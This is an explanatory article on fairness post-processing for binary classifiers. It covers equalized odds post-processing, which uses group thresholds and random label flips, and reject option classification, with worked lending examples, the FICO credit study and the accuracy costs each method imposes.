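# Equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification: how threshold-adjusting fairness methods lose accuracy

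## Error rates, thresholds and fairness criteria

Fairness post-processing changes the rule that turns a trained model's outputs into approvals or refusals, without retraining the model, so that the decisions treat groups of people more equally. Equalized odds post-processing gives each group its own decision threshold and, where thresholds alone are not enough, decides some cases at random. Reject option classification takes the cases the model was least sure about, approves those from the group judged disadvantaged and refuses those from the other group. Both methods usually reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies a great deal between applications.

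The models discussed here are binary classifiers, which sort cases into a positive and a negative class, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Most first compute a score between 0 and 1, interpreted as the estimated probability that the true outcome is positive. Cases that score above a threshold get a positive prediction, and the rest get a negative one.

### A confusion table for two groups

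An imaginary lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and approves everyone its model predicts will repay. Unlike a real lender, it also learns whether each applicant it rejected would have repaid. Sorting the applicants by outcome and decision gives a confusion table.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives, TP) | 48 | 18 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 12 |
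| Would default, approved (false positives, FP) | 8 | 7 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives, TN) | 32 | 63 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 60% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 56% | 25% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 81% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% |
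| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the true positive and true negative rates | 80% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 72% |

Accuracy is almost the same in the two groups, yet an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 60% chance in group B. Accuracy doesn't reflect this gap because most of group B would default, and the model identifies defaulters well. If the lender refused everyone in group B, it would still be right 70% of the time, but its balanced accuracy for that group would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

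### Moving the threshold

Suppose the model gives group B only four scores, and the scores are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten people with a score of 0.9 repay, six in ten people with a score of 0.6 repay, and so on.

| Score | People in group B | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

A threshold of 0.5 approves the top two rows, which gives the confusion table above. Other thresholds give other error rates.

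| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 1% | 78% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 81% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 23% | 78% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold can only add approvals, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate rise together. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold produces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which runs from the corner where the lender refuses everyone to the corner where it approves everyone. The closer the curve comes to the top left, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters. Each threshold corresponds to one operating point on the curve. Each group has its own curve, and the same threshold can correspond to quite different points on the two curves.

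For a calibrated score, no threshold gives higher accuracy than 0.5. If a person's score is s, a positive prediction is right with probability s and a negative one with probability 1 − s, so a positive prediction is more likely to be right exactly when s exceeds 0.5. The expected loss from changing a decision grows with the score's distance from 0.5. Approving someone with score 0.4 replaces a 60% chance of being right with a 40% chance, an expected loss of 0.2 correct decisions. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 does this for 15 people and loses three correct decisions, which reduces accuracy from 81% to 78%. Approving the 60 people with score 0.1 as well would lose another 0.8 correct decisions per person.

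A threshold of 0.5 is guaranteed to maximize accuracy only if the scores are calibrated. If they are not, shifting the threshold can raise accuracy. Even with calibrated scores, 0.5 is best only for plain accuracy. If a bad loan costs the lender four times as much as rejecting a good one, the lender's best threshold is 0.8. Balanced accuracy peaks where the threshold equals the base rate, which is 0.3 in group B. Moving that group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore lowers accuracy by three points but raises balanced accuracy by nearly four.

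### Four fairness criteria

Ŷ denotes the prediction, Y the true outcome, S the score and G the group. Each criterion below must hold for every group.

| Criterion | What must hold | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 given G) is the same | 56% and 25%: fails |
| Equal opportunity | equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and G) is the same | 80% and 60%: fails |
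| Equalized odds | equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | fails on both |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 given S = s and G) = s, for every score s | holds in group B by construction; suppose it holds in group A too |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, to which they had two objections. First, a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, since perfect predictions would select 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor. The second objection holds only where the recorded outcomes can be trusted, and Chouldechova (2017),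 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considered parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection.

The argument for calibration is that it lets a decision-maker read a score the same way for every group. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of the outcome in one group and a 45% chance in the other, the decision-maker has a reason to treat equal scores differently by group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) pointed out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

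None of the criteria identifies the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics for score, outcome and group. In one, the best score depends on group membership or a proxy for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it depends only on a feature that bears directly on repayment, such as wealth. Most people would judge the two situations differently, but no test based only on those statistics can distinguish them.

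### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the lender buys a better score for group B and can now achieve a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. In group B the lender approves 24 of the 30 repayers and 14 of the 70 defaulters. The selection rate is 38% in group B and 56% in group A, so demographic parity fails. Of those approved, 63% repay in group B and 86% in group A, so approval is now a much weaker sign of repayment in group B, even though the error rates are equal.

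No cleverer model would escape this, short of a perfect one. Chouldechova wrote the constraint as an equation between the base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is 1.5 for group A and 0.43 for group B. If the two groups have the same PPV, a condition called predictive parity, and the same FNR, then group A's false positive rate must be 3.5 times group B's. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending, where "positive" means that the defendant reoffends. In the Florida data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates, the equation implies that a tool with equal PPV and FNR would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white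 defendants.

Predictive parity differs from calibration. The lender's original scores were calibrated in both groups, but 86% of approved applicants repaid in group A and 72% in group B, because more of group A's approved applicants had scores well above the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for calibrated scores. Instead of equal error rates, they required the two groups to have the same average score among people who are truly positive, and the same average score among people who are truly negative. These two conditions and calibration within groups can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

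Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If truly negative people have an average score of x and truly positive people an average score of y, the same in both groups, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This gives x = 1.5(1 − y) for group A and x = 0.43(1 − y) for group B. Both equations hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. Unless the model makes no mistakes, the higher base rate raises everyone's score, including the scores of people who will turn out negative.

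Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as algorithms. It does allow some combinations of fewer criteria. Equal opportunity is compatible with predictive parity if false positive rates may differ, and equalized odds can be achieved by giving up calibration. An institution that equalizes error rates on a calibrated score gives up calibration, whether or not it intends to.

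### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Researchers divide the methods for closing such gaps by where they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight or altering their labels. In-processing changes the training itself, often by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity the model minimises. Post-processing changes the model's decisions after training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications and found that 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one.

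Post-processing is less studied than pre-processing or in-processing, but often the easiest to adopt. Pre-processing requires the training data and in-processing requires control of the training (*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, 2023), whereas most post-processing methods work on the output of any model. Fitting them takes a sample of past cases with scores, groups and true outcomes. The model does not need retraining, so an institution that rents its model from a vendor can still apply them. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines that situation in vendor-controlled early warning systems. For demographic parity or equal true positive rates, the most accurate rule always uses a separate threshold for each group, a result that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reviews. This result assumes a good score. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues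 (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, list lost predictive power among the usual drawbacks of post-processing.

The decision rule also requires each person's group at the moment of decision, even if the model never used it, and the law may forbid that. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses one threshold for everyone on the ground that separate thresholds by protected characteristic are unlawful disparate treatment in many regulated fields. According to the Wisconsin Attorney General's *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, sex or national origin.

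### Two meanings of "reject option"

In the older sense of the term, a reject option lets a model withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong, and a human expert may take the case instead. This is also called selective classification. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, apply it where withholding a decision does less harm than making a wrong one. If withholding does a fifth as much harm, the lender should withhold whenever the chance of error exceeds one in five, which happens for scores between 0.2 and 0.8. In group B, that removes the 30 people with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The model decides the other 70 cases and gets 63 right, so its accuracy is 90% and its coverage, the share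 of cases that receive a prediction, is 70%.

In the fairness literature, the phrase usually means relabelling. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, start from the same band of uncertain cases but replace the model's labels there with new ones based on group. If group B is the disadvantaged group, all 30 people in the band get loans, including the 15 with a score of 0.4 whom the model would have refused. Everyone still gets a decision, but accuracy in group B falls from 81% to 78%. The textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* explains that assigning each case its more likely class minimises expected error, and relabelling departs from that rule.

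Accuracy can therefore rise to 90% or fall to 78% with the same 30 applicants, depending on which "reject option" the lender uses, and the 90% leaves out the hardest cases. Some methods combine both options. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that withholds a prediction that looks fair but uncertain, or confident but unfair, and passes it to a human reviewer. The system flips a prediction that looks both unfair and uncertain.

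## Equalized odds on credit scores

Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds post-processing replaces a model's decisions with those of a derived predictor, a rule based only on the model's output, the person's group and, in some cases, random chance.

### Flipping labels

Suppose the model outputs only labels, approve or refuse, and no scores. The derived predictor then consists of four probabilities, two for each group: p₁, the probability of approving someone the model approved, and p₀, the probability of approving someone the model refused. Setting p₁ to 1 and p₀ to 0 leaves the model's decisions as they were. In general, a group's error rates become

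new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

where FPR and TPR are the model's own false positive and true positive rates in that group.

Four settings of p₁ and p₀ mark the corners of the region a group can reach on the ROC plane, where the horizontal axis is the false positive rate and the vertical axis is the true positive rate. Refusing everyone gives (0, 0), approving everyone gives (1, 1), keeping the predicted labels gives (FPR, TPR), and reversing them gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). Any other choice of p₁ and p₀ gives a weighted average of these four points, so the group can reach exactly the points in their convex hull, which is a parallelogram.

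Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where the two parallelograms overlap. The best choice is the point in the overlap with the smallest expected loss. The loss and both fairness conditions are linear in the four probabilities, so Hardt and colleagues could write the search as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that software solves exactly.

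In this example, two groups each have 100 applicants, half of whom would repay. The model's false and true positive rates (FPR, TPR) are (0.10, 0.90) in group A and (0.30, 0.70) in group B, so it classifies 90% of group A and 70% of group B correctly. Because half of each group would repay, accuracy equals ½ + ½ × (TPR − FPR), and the best common point is the one with the largest TPR − FPR. Group B's parallelogram lies entirely inside group A's, so their overlap is group B's parallelogram. Its best point is the corner where the model already operates for group B, (0.30, 0.70).

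Group A has to move there, so its probabilities must satisfy 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₀ = 0.3 and 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₀ = 0.7, which gives p₁ = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.25. The lender therefore reverses a random quarter of its decisions about group A. On average, this makes 22.5 of the 90 correct decisions wrong and corrects 2.5 of the 10 wrong ones, leaving 70 correct. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and nobody in group B gets a different decision. Critics call this levelling down.

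Equal opportunity would lose less accuracy than equalized odds on the same labels. Group B again keeps its decisions, so it still gains nothing, while the lender randomly rejects 22% of the group A applicants whom the model approved. This lowers group A's true positive rate to 70% and its false positive rate to 8%. Overall accuracy is 75.6%.

The lender in the previous section has a model that operates at (0.20, 0.80) in group A and (0.10, 0.60) in group B, and neither point lies inside the other group's parallelogram. The best common point is where the edges of the two parallelograms cross, at about (0.16, 0.63). To reach it, the lender randomly refuses 22% of the people approved in group A and randomly approves 6% of the people refused in group B. Overall accuracy falls from 80.5% to 74.5%. Balanced accuracy falls from 80% in group A and 75% in group B to 73% in both. Tang and Zhang (2022),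 in *Attainability and Optimality*, noted that a classifier built by flipping labels performs no better than the original did on its weakest group, and often performs worse.

### Randomised thresholds

With a score, the lender can choose at random between two thresholds to reach any point on the straight line joining the thresholds' points on a group's ROC curve. The lender can therefore reach the whole area between the diagonal and the curve, including any dents in the curve that a straight line would bridge. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) builds a post-processing method on this region.

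Two thresholds per group are always enough to satisfy equalized odds. The lender refuses everyone below the lower threshold, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves those in between at random with a set probability. A single threshold for each group, without randomness, works only at a point that lies on every group's ROC curve, and the curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. Tang and Zhang derived the exact conditions under which a classifier without randomness can satisfy equalized odds, and found them restrictive.

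The geometry also explains why the method loses accuracy. At a given false positive rate, a group's true positive rate can be anything up to the height of its curve. The highest rate that every group can reach is therefore the height of the lowest curve. The lender brings the other groups down to that rate by discarding some of the information in their scores. If the curves cross, different groups set the limit at different false positive rates.

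How much scores help depends on the groups' ROC curves. If the lender had used group B's four scores instead of its labels, it could have lowered that group's threshold to 0.25 and moved both groups to (0.23, 0.80), with only a few random flips for group A. Accuracy would be 78.4%, against 74.5% from labels alone, and the approval rate among group B's repayers would rise from 60% to 80%. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) proved more generally that where ROC curves are concave, combining flips with threshold changes can raise accuracy above what flips alone achieve, without widening the equalized odds gap. But in the example with accuracies of 90% and 70%, scores would not help if (0.30, 0.70) is the most accurate point on group B's curve.

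In the most favourable case, the two groups' ROC curves nearly coincide, and a shared threshold puts the groups at different points along them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates this case with two groups that have base rates of 50% and 30% and receive calibrated risk scores. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 brings its rates to 26.9% and 26.6%, close to the first group's, without randomizing any decisions. Overall accuracy falls only from 75.1% to 72.9%, but the share of the second group's positive predictions that are correct drops from 68.5% to 53.9%.

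Equal opportunity avoids coin tosses in far more cases than equalized odds does, because the groups need the same true positive rate but can have different false positive rates. A continuous ROC curve reaches every true positive rate between 0 and 1, so each group needs only a single threshold. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives thresholds of this kind on the assumption that scores are spread smoothly, with no clusters at single values. Group B's scores don't meet that assumption. Its thresholds allow true positive rates of 60% and 80% but nothing in between, so the lender could reach 70% only by tossing a coin for the people who score 0.4.

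### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 American TransRisk scores, which the credit bureau TransUnion produced in 2003. They treated these as FICO scores, the best-known American credit rating. The scores run from 300 to 850. They counted a person as defaulting if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The four groups were Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black.

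Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default on any account. The researchers therefore assumed a lender that breaks even at 82%, for which a bad loan costs about 4.6 times what a good one earns. The default rate on a particular new loan was only about 2% at the same score, but they used the broader measure because it made the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see. They then computed the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

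| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of its members do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone, at 620 | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group with a coin toss between them, so that the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
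| Demographic parity | One per group, so that the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

The study plotted the group thresholds but did not list their values. Within each group, the equal opportunity threshold and the average equalized odds threshold fell between the maximum-profit threshold and the demographic parity threshold.

Race-blind lending came within 1% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed that gap. Equal opportunity removed the gap but lowered profit by 7.2% from the maximum, while equalized odds lowered it by 19.8%.

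Those two costs differ because the groups have different ROC curves. The scores predicted default best for white applicants. Under equal opportunity, the lender can benefit from that accuracy, because the false positive rate can be lower for white applicants than for the others. Under equalized odds, it has to classify every group as poorly as the group whose defaults the scores predict least accurately. It also lent more cautiously, so non-defaulters in all four groups, including that one, found loans slightly harder to get than under equal opportunity.

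These figures are shares of profit, and because the errors differ so much in cost, they do not translate into shares of accuracy. They also leave out the error of fitting thresholds to a sample, since the researchers treated the repayment rates and score distributions as known exactly. A real lender would have to estimate eight thresholds for equalized odds, with the least data for the smallest groups. Chai and colleagues point out that flipping labels has a related problem, because the region a group can reach differs between training data and new data, so a solution computed on one may not exist on the other.

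### Could another method lose less?

Hardt and colleagues proved that, of all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, however they were trained, one of the most accurate is always a derived predictor built on the Bayes-optimal score. This ideal score is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the data record about a person, including their group.

The proof replaces any fair classifier that uses all of a person's features with a rule that uses only the score and group. For each applicant, the rule picks at random another person with the same score and group and returns the classifier's decision for that person. Among people with the same Bayes-optimal score and group, the remaining features carry no further information about the outcome, so the new rule has the same error rates as the classifier, and therefore the same loss and fairness. The argument also covers equal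 opportunity and any other criterion that depends only on predictions, outcomes and groups. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the analysis of optimal rules to several sensitive attributes at once, such as race and sex, and includes equalized odds among its criteria.

Real scores are not Bayes-optimal, so a second theorem bounds the damage. For each group, each true outcome and each threshold, compare the share of people above the threshold under the real score R and under the ideal score R\*. The largest difference is the conditional Kolmogorov distance, d_K. Then

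loss of the derived rule ≤ loss of the best equalized odds rule + 2√2 × d_K(R, R\*).

If no share differs by more than two percentage points, the lender makes at most 5.7 extra errors per hundred decisions. At five points, the limit rises to 14, which is more than the whole loss in the worked example. No institution can calculate the distance for its own model, because it does not know the ideal score. The extra errors are also counted relative to the best rule that satisfies equalized odds, which may itself be much less accurate than the unadjusted model. Hardt and colleagues said that their rule need not be good in an absolute sense.

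The guarantee also requires a score. Tang and Zhang showed that when an institution post-processes only labels, training a model with the fairness constraint built in can always do at least as well, because training can use all the features. Woodworth and colleagues had already constructed a case in which correcting a finished classifier does far worse than retraining it. Tang and Zhang also objected to randomness in high-stakes decisions. Two applicants from the same group with the same score may get opposite decisions without violating equalized odds, which constrains only group averages.

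Some of the accuracy loss, though, comes from equalized odds itself, and no method can avoid it. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derived an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier for a given permitted gap in error rates between groups. They compared this limit with existing fair classifiers on COMPAS, US census income data and law school records, and concluded that large statistical differences between groups can prevent a classifier from combining high accuracy with low bias.

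Equalized odds lowers accuracy much more if the lender may not use group membership. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, compares two signals about an outcome that is positive half the time. The first is wrong 10% of the time in both groups. The second is always right in one group and wrong 20% of the time in the other. (The paper proves the result for any error rate between 0 and 50%; 10% is an illustration.) Both signals allow 90% accuracy without a fairness constraint. Under equalized odds, a rule that uses only the signal keeps its 90% with the first, but with the second it can do no better than guessing, which is 50% accurate. If it approves more often after a positive signal than after a negative one, the error rates differ between the groups, so it has to ignore the signal. A rule that also uses group membership could flip a fifth of the decisions in the well-predicted group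 and reach 80% accuracy, 30 points higher than without it.

Adding demographic parity to equalized odds reduces accuracy further. When two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the selection rate in each is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, the selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which makes predictions useless for distinguishing outcomes. Chai and colleagues proved that the best classifier satisfying both criteria is no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the corresponding result for scores.

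### Who pays, and who has a reason to improve

Hardt and colleagues regard the cost as a merit of their approach. Without a fairness rule, a lender that predicts badly for a small group can turn most of its members away, including the good borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, which means accepting more defaulters from any group it predicts badly. Those defaults cost the lender money, which gives it an incentive to collect better data, something the applicants can't do themselves. Hardt and colleagues expected equalized odds to create a similar but much stronger incentive.

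The worked example supports the last claim. Suppose better data would raise accuracy in group B from 70% to 75% by moving the group to the point (0.25, 0.75). Overall accuracy would rise by 2.5 points without a fairness rule. Under equalized odds it would rise by 5 points, because the lender could move group A to the new point too. If group B made up only a tenth of applicants, the gain would be half a point without the rule and still 5 points with it.

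By the same arithmetic, equalized odds gives the lender no incentive to improve predictions for group A, because it would have to cancel the improvement by randomising some decisions. The lender could even let group A's accuracy fall from 90% to 70% without losing anything. It gains only from better predictions for the group that currently limits accuracy. If both groups start on the same curve, improving predictions for one brings no gain until the other catches up.

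The incentive also depends on the lender having some way to improve its predictions. If the errors in group B reflect events that nobody could predict from the available data, such as illness or redundancy, equalized odds imposes a cost that the lender cannot reduce. New data must also cost less than the lender would gain from it, and the lender must be unable to escape the rule, for instance by leaving the market. Hardt and colleagues advised institutions to apply post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. In that situation the incentive cannot lead to more investment, though the prospect of having to comply might have encouraged it earlier.

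Equalized odds post-processing harms some applicants as well as the lender. In the worked example, the approval rate among group A's repayers drops from 90% to 70%, because the method randomly rejects some applicants who would have repaid.

Other work supports the incentive in particular settings. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a job portal that can identify the one strong candidate in the majority group, but cannot tell which member of an underrepresented group is slightly stronger. Finding out would help the portal little if it were free to ignore fairness, because the candidate it has already identified is almost as good, but would help much more if it had to treat candidates fairly under uncertainty. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) likewise traces part of the disparity between groups to uncertainty, and warns that withholding group identifiers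 and other sensitive features from a model can make the disparity worse.

An institution can also address the cause of unequal error rates directly. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes equalizing error rates by gathering more information about some groups or individuals than others, within a budget. If the extra features better separate good and bad risks, they raise the lower ROC curve without changing the higher one, whereas random flips worsen predictions for the group with the higher curve. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) gives conditions under which new features help the worse-predicted group without affecting the other. In its hiring example, an interview lets applicants show strengths that don't appear on a résumé.

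*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that such proposals treat data collection as neutral, even though the groups in question are often already heavily surveilled. The objection is stronger for policing than for lending, where applicants come forward themselves. But a bank still burdens a group when it demands more documents from that group than from another.

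Some fairness measures discourage data collection. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses one that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. Collecting more records on a small group then increases that group's measured unfairness, so a model that passed the test may later fail it. Equalized odds does not weight groups by size, so a small group can limit the accuracy achievable for every group.

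### A funding gap that widened

Equalizing error rates can preserve or widen a difference that applicants care about more. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, built an artificial loan dataset to demonstrate this. Women and men had the same distributions of salaries, which averaged $50,000, and base loan amounts, which averaged $500,000. An applicant qualified if the base amount was at most ten times salary, which was true of half of each group. Women requested $50,000 more than their base amounts, but the qualifying rule ignored the extra $50,000.

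A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, reached 83.3% accuracy on test data. Enforcing equalized odds reduced that to about 79.5% and widened the difference in average funding to $25,384 in the women's favour. Because the groups have equal base rates, equal error rates imply equal approval rates. The lender approves about half of each group, so an extra $50,000 per request becomes roughly $25,000 per applicant. The unadjusted model's gap was smaller, presumably because it approved women somewhat less often.

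Equalized odds met its own standard, because qualified women and qualified men had the same chance of a loan, but the criterion ignores loan size. The researchers designed the data to separate the chance of getting a loan from its size, so the example shows that equalized odds can conflict with equal funding but doesn't show how often this happens. The lender could have equalized funding with a smaller loss of accuracy. When Pichler and colleagues made average funding the fairness condition, in a linear program much like the one for equalized odds, the funding gap closed and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

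## Reject option classification on income and crime data

Equalized odds post-processing treats the recorded outcomes as correct and equalizes error rates measured against them. Reject option classification is based on the suspicion that the recorded labels reflect past decision-makers' prejudice. It therefore aims for equal selection rates, which can be measured without those labels, by changing the model's least certain predictions. Kamiran and colleagues introduced the method in 2012 and later extended it.

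### The relabelling rule

The method assumes a simple model of prejudice. A decision-maker first gives each applicant a merit score m, without regard to sex or race. A fixed bias b then raises the score to m + b for the favoured group and lowers it to m − b for the disadvantaged group, and the decision depends on the shifted score. The shift changes the outcome only for people whose merit lies within b of the cut-off, so an outstanding woman is still accepted and a very weak man is still rejected. Kamiran and colleagues compare this to an admissions committee with a few prejudiced members, who can change the outcome only for borderline applicants.

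Someone who has only the final decisions cannot observe m or b, so the method instead uses the score p of a classifier trained on those decisions and a parameter θ between 0.5 and 1. The critical region contains all scores from 1 − θ to θ. The method gives the favourable label to members of the disadvantaged group in this region and the unfavourable label to everyone else in it. It keeps the classifier's labels for all other scores. The user must specify which group is disadvantaged, and a wrong choice widens the gap.

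The rule amounts to two thresholds, 1 − θ for the disadvantaged group and θ for the other. At θ = 0.6, a woman needs a score of at least 0.4 and a man needs more than 0.6. Weighting the two kinds of error differently in each group gives the same thresholds.

| Error | Cost in the disadvantaged group | Cost in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a true positive | θ/(1 − θ) | 1 |
| Approving a true negative | 1 | θ/(1 − θ) |

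The expected loss from approving a disadvantaged applicant with score p is 1 − p, and the expected loss from refusing them is pθ/(1 − θ). Approval has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds 1 − θ. At θ = 0.6, wrongly refusing a woman counts as 1.5 times as bad as wrongly approving her, and at θ = 0.9, nine times as bad. An institution can debate this ratio more easily than θ itself.

The assumption that prejudice mainly affects borderline decisions is open to doubt. A score near 0.5 means that similar people received mixed decisions, which missing information can cause as easily as prejudice can. Prejudice can also affect clear cases. For example, an employer who discards a fifth of the good applications from women at random loses the best candidates as often as the borderline ones.

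Even then, the two thresholds can be right. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives formulas for how wrong labels distort a score. If a fifth of the truly positive women have negative labels, a woman with a true chance q gets a score of 0.8q, so a score of 0.4 corresponds to a true chance of 0.5. If a fifth of the truly negative men have positive labels, a true chance of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.6. Thresholds of 1 − θ for women and θ for men correct the bias exactly when both shares of wrong labels equal 2θ − 1, provided the scores are calibrated to the recorded labels within each group. If only the women's labels are wrong, raising the men's threshold just adds errors.

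### What each flip costs

If the labels are correct and the scores are calibrated, flipping the decision for a person with score p reduces the number of correct decisions by |2p − 1| on average, or 0.2 at a score of 0.4. Reject option classification flips decisions only for members of the disadvantaged group with scores between 1 − θ and 0.5, and members of the other group with scores between 0.5 and θ. If their scores are spread evenly over those ranges, each flip loses θ − 0.5 correct decisions on average, which is 0.1 at θ = 0.6 and 0.4 at θ = 0.9.

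A wider band also flips more decisions. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, θ = 0.6 flips 10% of all decisions, moves the two selection rates 20 points relative to each other, and lowers accuracy by one point. At θ = 0.9, the rule flips 40% of decisions, moves the rates by 80 points, and lowers accuracy by 16 points. The shift is four times as large but the accuracy loss is sixteen times as large, so closing a small gap loses less accuracy per point than closing a large one.

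Kamiran and colleagues argued that the method loses as little accuracy as possible, because no other set of the same number of flips would have a lower expected loss. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, a study of credit scoring, likewise state that relabelling only near the boundary minimises the error. This is true for a given number of flips, but not for a given reduction in the gap when the groups differ in size. With 100 women and 200 men, approving one more woman with a score of 0.4 narrows the gap by one percentage point, while refusing one more man with a score of 0.6 narrows it by half a point. Each flip loses 0.2 correct decisions on average. Reaching parity with the least loss of accuracy would mean moving the women's threshold twice as far from 0.5 as the men's, but reject option classification always moves both by the same amount.

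Overconfident models complicate the choice of θ because they push scores towards 0 and 1. Few people score near 0.5, so θ has to rise a long way before the gap changes. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats overlapping features as if they were independent evidence, often behaves like this. Suppose it gives a score of 0.07 to people whose real chance is 0.3. The band would include them at θ = 0.7 if the model were calibrated, but with this model it includes them only at θ = 0.93. Flipping each of their predictions loses 0.4 correct decisions on average, whereas it would lose 0.86 if the score were accurate. A wide band therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy.

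### How parity can open other gaps

The extreme case is a classifier that would otherwise make no mistakes. Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. If the classifier must select 35% of each group, it has to reject 15 of the 50 positives in the first and approve 15 of the 80 negatives in the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 85% |
| Selection rates | 50% and 20% | 35% and 35% |
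| True positive rates | 100% and 100% | 70% and 100% |
| False positive rates | 0% and 0% | 0% and 19% |

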